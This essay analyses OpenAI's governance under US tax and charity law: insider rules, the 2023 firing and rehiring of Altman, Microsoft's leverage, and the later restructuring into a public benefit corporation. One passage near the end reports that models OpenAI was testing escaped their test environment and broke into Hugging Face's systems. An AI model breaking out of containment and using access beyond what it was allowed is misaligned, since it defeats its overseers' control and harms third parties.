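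The eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person*, a federal regulation, automatically classes voting directors, chief executives and finance chiefs as insiders, along with their close relatives and companies in which insiders own more than 35 percent. For everyone else, insider status depends on facts such as whether the person founded the charity or shares authority over much of its budget. In one example, a charity puts its only hospital into a joint venture, which hires an outside company to run the hospital. That company is an insider, even though it has no seat on the charity's board and answers to the venture's board.

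The hospital example fits Altman better than Microsoft. He ran the business through which the nonprofit did nearly all its work, so he would have remained an insider during the months when he had no board seat. Microsoft supplied money but did not manage OpenAI. Its 40 percent share of the profits doesn't bring it under the 35 percent rule either, because that rule covers companies that insiders own, not companies that own part of a charity's business.

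Leff is probably right about Microsoft on these facts, but he makes the question sound more settled than it is. In 2015, he argued against reading the hospital example broadly. Someone could argue that an investor has substantial influence, even without a vote, if a charity's whole business depends on that investor's money. Whether Microsoft had that kind of influence depends partly on how much its pressure mattered during the crisis.

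### What OpenAI meant by "independent"

The control test assumes that the people in control have no financial reason to favour investors. OpenAI promised that most of its directors would be independent, but Chan Loui objected that it defined independence only as not holding equity in OpenAI. A director could own a large stake in one of OpenAI's suppliers and still qualify as independent. Musk alleged in his complaint that Altman had significant interests in companies that did business with OpenAI. If so, Chan Loui wrote, Altman could gain from OpenAI's success without owning its shares.

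Under OpenAI's definition, even a salaried employee could count as independent if they held no shares. The hospital cases suggest a stricter definition. In the venture the IRS approved, the charity planned to appoint community leaders who did not work at the hospital or do business with it. In the St. David's case, the government argued that two of the charity's own appointees were not independent because they were doctors at the partnership's hospitals.

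This weakens one step in Leff's argument. He expected OpenAI to keep passing the control test after the crisis because most of the new directors would be "financially independent". Whether they were depends on their other investments and business ties as well as their OpenAI shares. The objection does not show that any particular director had a conflict, and Leff's view of the law would still hold if OpenAI adopted a better definition of independence.

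### The dispute over OpenAI's exemption

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in return for a minority stake. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. Writing in ProMarket in 2025, Chan Loui argued that the nonprofit would be abandoning its purpose, because its main job was to oversee how OpenAI developed AGI. A charity needs a court's permission to change its purpose, and must usually show that the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.

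Chan Loui understood OpenAI's position to be that only the nonprofit's activities would change, since it could still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. She found this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose purpose was so closely tied to controlling a particular business. Management could also argue that the old purpose had become impracticable because investors would no longer accept the nonprofit's control. She answered that the purpose did not require OpenAI to build AGI first.

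In April 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion on terms that could require it to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. An investor with that much leverage can influence a board without having a vote. The Fifth Circuit was concerned with this sort of influence when it looked beyond formal control.

Chan Loui's objection mainly concerns state charity law. The nonprofit might have kept its federal exemption as a grant-making charity even without control of the business, but tax law would still have restricted the price at which it could sell that control. When a charity sells an asset for less than it is worth, the discount is inurement if the buyer is an insider and may be a private benefit if the buyer is an outsider. Only the IRS can enforce these federal rules.

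Leff did not accuse anyone of inurement, but he thought an official inquiry might be appropriate. An obvious place to start would be the alleged business ties between OpenAI and Altman's other companies. If Altman and other insiders owned more than 35 percent of a company and OpenAI overpaid it, the excess would count as inurement even if Altman owned no OpenAI shares. If their stake were smaller, investigators would have to show that the benefit had reached Altman indirectly.

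## Did the firing and rehiring show that nonprofit control works?

Under the control test, tax law presumes that a business serves charity if a charity controls it. So it matters a lot whether the OpenAI nonprofit was really in control in November 2023, and Leff sees evidence on both sides.

Leff sees the firing as evidence that nonprofit control works, because directors with no financial stake removed the head of the business against the wishes of its main investor. The reversal troubles him, and he suggests two explanations without choosing between them. The control test may give too much weight to formal facts, such as whether disinterested people sit on the board, and too little to "who really has the power in the relationship". Or the directors may have changed their minds about what was best for OpenAI.

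Leff is still optimistic. He considers a board of disinterested directors with a duty to a social mission "the best chance we have for true social enterprises", and he calls a tax-exempt nonprofit parent "the best existing approach". If charities can't take part in a business as expensive as AI, they will have to leave it to ordinary companies or the government. Because Leff is comparing nonprofit control with the alternatives, one failure wouldn't refute him unless it showed that nonprofit control was worthless or that something else would work better.

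### What the vote proved

The vote of 17 November showed that four directors could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent. It is much weaker evidence that they could resist pressure, because Microsoft learned of the decision too late to apply any before the vote. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Satya Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

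The pressure came after the firing, and the board resisted it for about four days. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that by Monday evening Nadella was signalling that Microsoft would play a bigger role in OpenAI's governance. Four days is not long, but at an ordinary company the main investors could probably have replaced the directors.

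### Leverage without a vote

In its January letter to California's attorney general, Public Citizen (2024) described a fight between the nonprofit and the for-profit business, and concluded that "the for-profit won". The group's president, Robert Weissman, pointed to Microsoft's job offer, its new observer seat, and the employees' interest in the coming share sale. He also quoted Helen Toner as saying that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Weissman argued that if directors lost their seats for trying to supervise it, the nonprofit seemed to be "the subordinate partner".

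In the letter, Weissman relied heavily on press reports and overlooked Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing and kept his seat. But he was asking for an investigation and did not claim to have proved his case. He was also right to look beyond the board, since neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation of the power that employees and Microsoft had over OpenAI. The term "amoral drift" comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that public companies gradually give up their social aims because their boards fear takeovers and believe they must maximize shareholder value. OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, but it had given employees and Microsoft large stakes in its future profits and could not operate without their labour and computers. The chapter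 calls such groups "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose. Their February 2024 share sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the November 2023 firing, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. Observers believe much of Microsoft's investment took the form of cloud computing credits, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would paralyse OpenAI's work.

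Leff admits that his account of the crisis is speculative. Some employees may have cared more about Altman, or about how the board had treated him, than about their shares, but a walkout would have done the same damage whatever their motives.

Leff worries that the control test is too formal. The courts' version already allows for informal power, but in the St. David's hospital case, the Fifth Circuit looked for "effective control" mainly in board seats, management contracts and the partnership's terms. A test based on such documents would probably not detect that most of a charity's workforce could move to its main investor within days.

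### Did the directors change their minds?

Ilya Sutskever changed his position, but his testimony does not suggest that he had changed his mind about Altman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying." Toner testified that no single incident caused the firing. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying the board was concerned about Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight."

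Sutskever came to support Altman's return after Microsoft offered to hire the staff and most of them threatened to quit. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* that Sutskever testified he had expected the company to be destroyed otherwise.

Both of Leff's explanations, then, were partly right about Sutskever. He reconsidered what was best for OpenAI, but he did so because other people had made keeping Altman out very damaging to the company. A director who honestly decides that the mission needs a functioning company is doing his duty. But if employees could use the same threat whenever the board tried to remove Altman, the board could dismiss him only with their consent. Sutskever's testimony does not establish why D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who held the deciding votes, gave way.

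### A bad plan or a weak structure?

A poorly prepared decision can fail even under a sound structure, and WilmerHale had already criticized the board's haste. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever said at the trial that his colleagues had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good." Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts blamed poor governance more than the lawyers. Nadella called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city" and complained that he never got a specific explanation.

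Better preparation would probably have helped. The directors could have found a permanent successor senior staff respected, explained their reasons to employees at once, and promised that the share sale would go ahead. Instead, they named two interim chief executives in three days and gave almost no details.

But preparation could not have solved everything. The directors had reason to be secretive, because Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the six board seats, and a warning to Microsoft would have given it time to make its job offer before the vote. Even with better planning, OpenAI would still have relied on Microsoft's computers and on employees with valuable shares. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that the structure may even have contributed to the mistake. The directors had no shareholders to answer to and were far from the daily work of the business, so they may not have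 realized how employees and Microsoft would react.

### Who chose the new directors?

Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. But he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He said he had wanted to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The offer may have been defensive, but it still made the employees' threat to leave much more credible.

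Musk's lawyers also showed the jury a text thread from 21 November 2023, in which Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors while he was negotiating his return. GeekWire reported the candidates' names after the court released a less redacted version. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to another candidate, Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. When asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, he said he didn't think safety was the problem.

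Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. None of its preferred candidates joined the board at first, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers "too risky a proposition", but Summers became a director. California Insider reported that Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and that Bret Taylor said the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones.

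Musk had alleged that Altman "hand picked" the new directors, but Leff expected the structure to keep passing the control test. The thread gives Musk's allegation some support, since Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the three people who took over. But Altman seems to have regarded the list as a compromise, since he complained about it to Microsoft's executives, it left him without a seat, and D'Angelo had just voted to fire him. Even so, a chief executive who helps choose his supervisors may have influence over them that a rule about financial interests would not cover.

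The thread also makes it easier to argue that Microsoft had "substantial influence" over the nonprofit, which would make Microsoft an insider under tax law. But the evidence is mixed, because the outgoing directors accepted Summers despite Smith's doubts and chose none of Microsoft's own candidates.

### Would another structure have done better?

Zingales was much less forgiving than Leff. In his own ProMarket article, he compared OpenAI to a charity that accepts a $50 million building for the free education of orphans and then uses it for an expensive private nursery. He thought OpenAI had plainly abandoned its public purpose for profit, and he feared that other founders would learn to finance start-ups with tax-deductible donations.

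In his comparison with a nursery for the rich, Zingales assumed what he needed to show. Such a nursery does nothing for orphans, but a charity may raise money from investors if it needs the money for its mission. Zingales also wrote that Altman had removed all the precautions meant to restrain OpenAI, but the nonprofit still controlled the business at the time.

Zingales's article supports Leff's position in one respect. He argued that a public benefit corporation would not have prevented what happened at OpenAI, because that form allows directors to pursue a social goal but does not require them to. If the founder leaves or stops caring about the goal, shareholders can do almost nothing to make the board pursue it. A nonprofit parent at least puts people with a duty to the mission above the company's directors.

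Tallarita agrees with Leff that the board needs wide discretion, since no contract can specify when to fire a chief executive. But he does not think insulating directors from investors is enough. He wants AI companies to disclose as much as public companies do, and to give outsiders the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. He admits that nobody may be able to design such a system.

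The Harvard Law Review chapter proposes changing what employees and suppliers stand to gain. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals, as judged by an outside body. It could also pay staff and suppliers in cash, using loans that it need not repay if it keeps to its social aims. But researchers can work elsewhere on easier terms, some risks may take decades to appear, and few investors want to make such loans. A company with a nonprofit parent could adopt any of these ideas, so they add to Leff's model more than they compete with it.

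### Could a board do the same today?

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after obtaining 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) examined in detail.

The nonprofit used to manage the business directly. Now it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it.

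The nonprofit therefore still has the legal power to have Altman dismissed. If the company's directors did not fire him themselves, the Foundation could replace them with people who would.

The directors' duties are more complicated now than in 2023. The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions, but they can also weigh shareholders' returns on other matters. WilmerHale found that the directors fired the chief executive in 2023 for reasons unrelated to product safety. If directors did the same today, they might have to take investors' interests into account. OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

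The nonprofit also has more to lose than it did in 2023, when its reported stake was about 2 percent, plus any profits above investors' caps. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued its current holding at close to $200 billion. Its directors have a duty to protect its assets, and if a botched firing halved the company's value, the nonprofit would lose about $100 billion. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

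In one way, nonprofit control has become easier to exercise. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, a much less drastic step than firing the chief executive. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice and had met no resistance. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had known about earlier failures of the same kind. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

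### The same people on two boards

The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors means little if the two boards have the same members. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Kolter was then the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who was not also a director of the company.

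The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that seat on 9 September and also joined the safety committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a stricter standard than trusting well-chosen directors.

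*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit. If the Foundation still decides by majority, those two would need four votes from directors who also sit on the company's board. Those directors would have to consider investors' returns in some company decisions but put the mission first when acting for the Foundation. The attorneys general require them to take annual training on their duties to each board.

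Leff's case for deference depends on directors having no financial interest in the outcome. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince lead companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* cited a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. The agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment. These ties make it harder to assume that the directors are disinterested, though they do not prove that anyone has put private gain first.

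OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers afterwards. Selling shares publicly would expose the company to the stock market pressure that Hart and Zingales originally had in mind.
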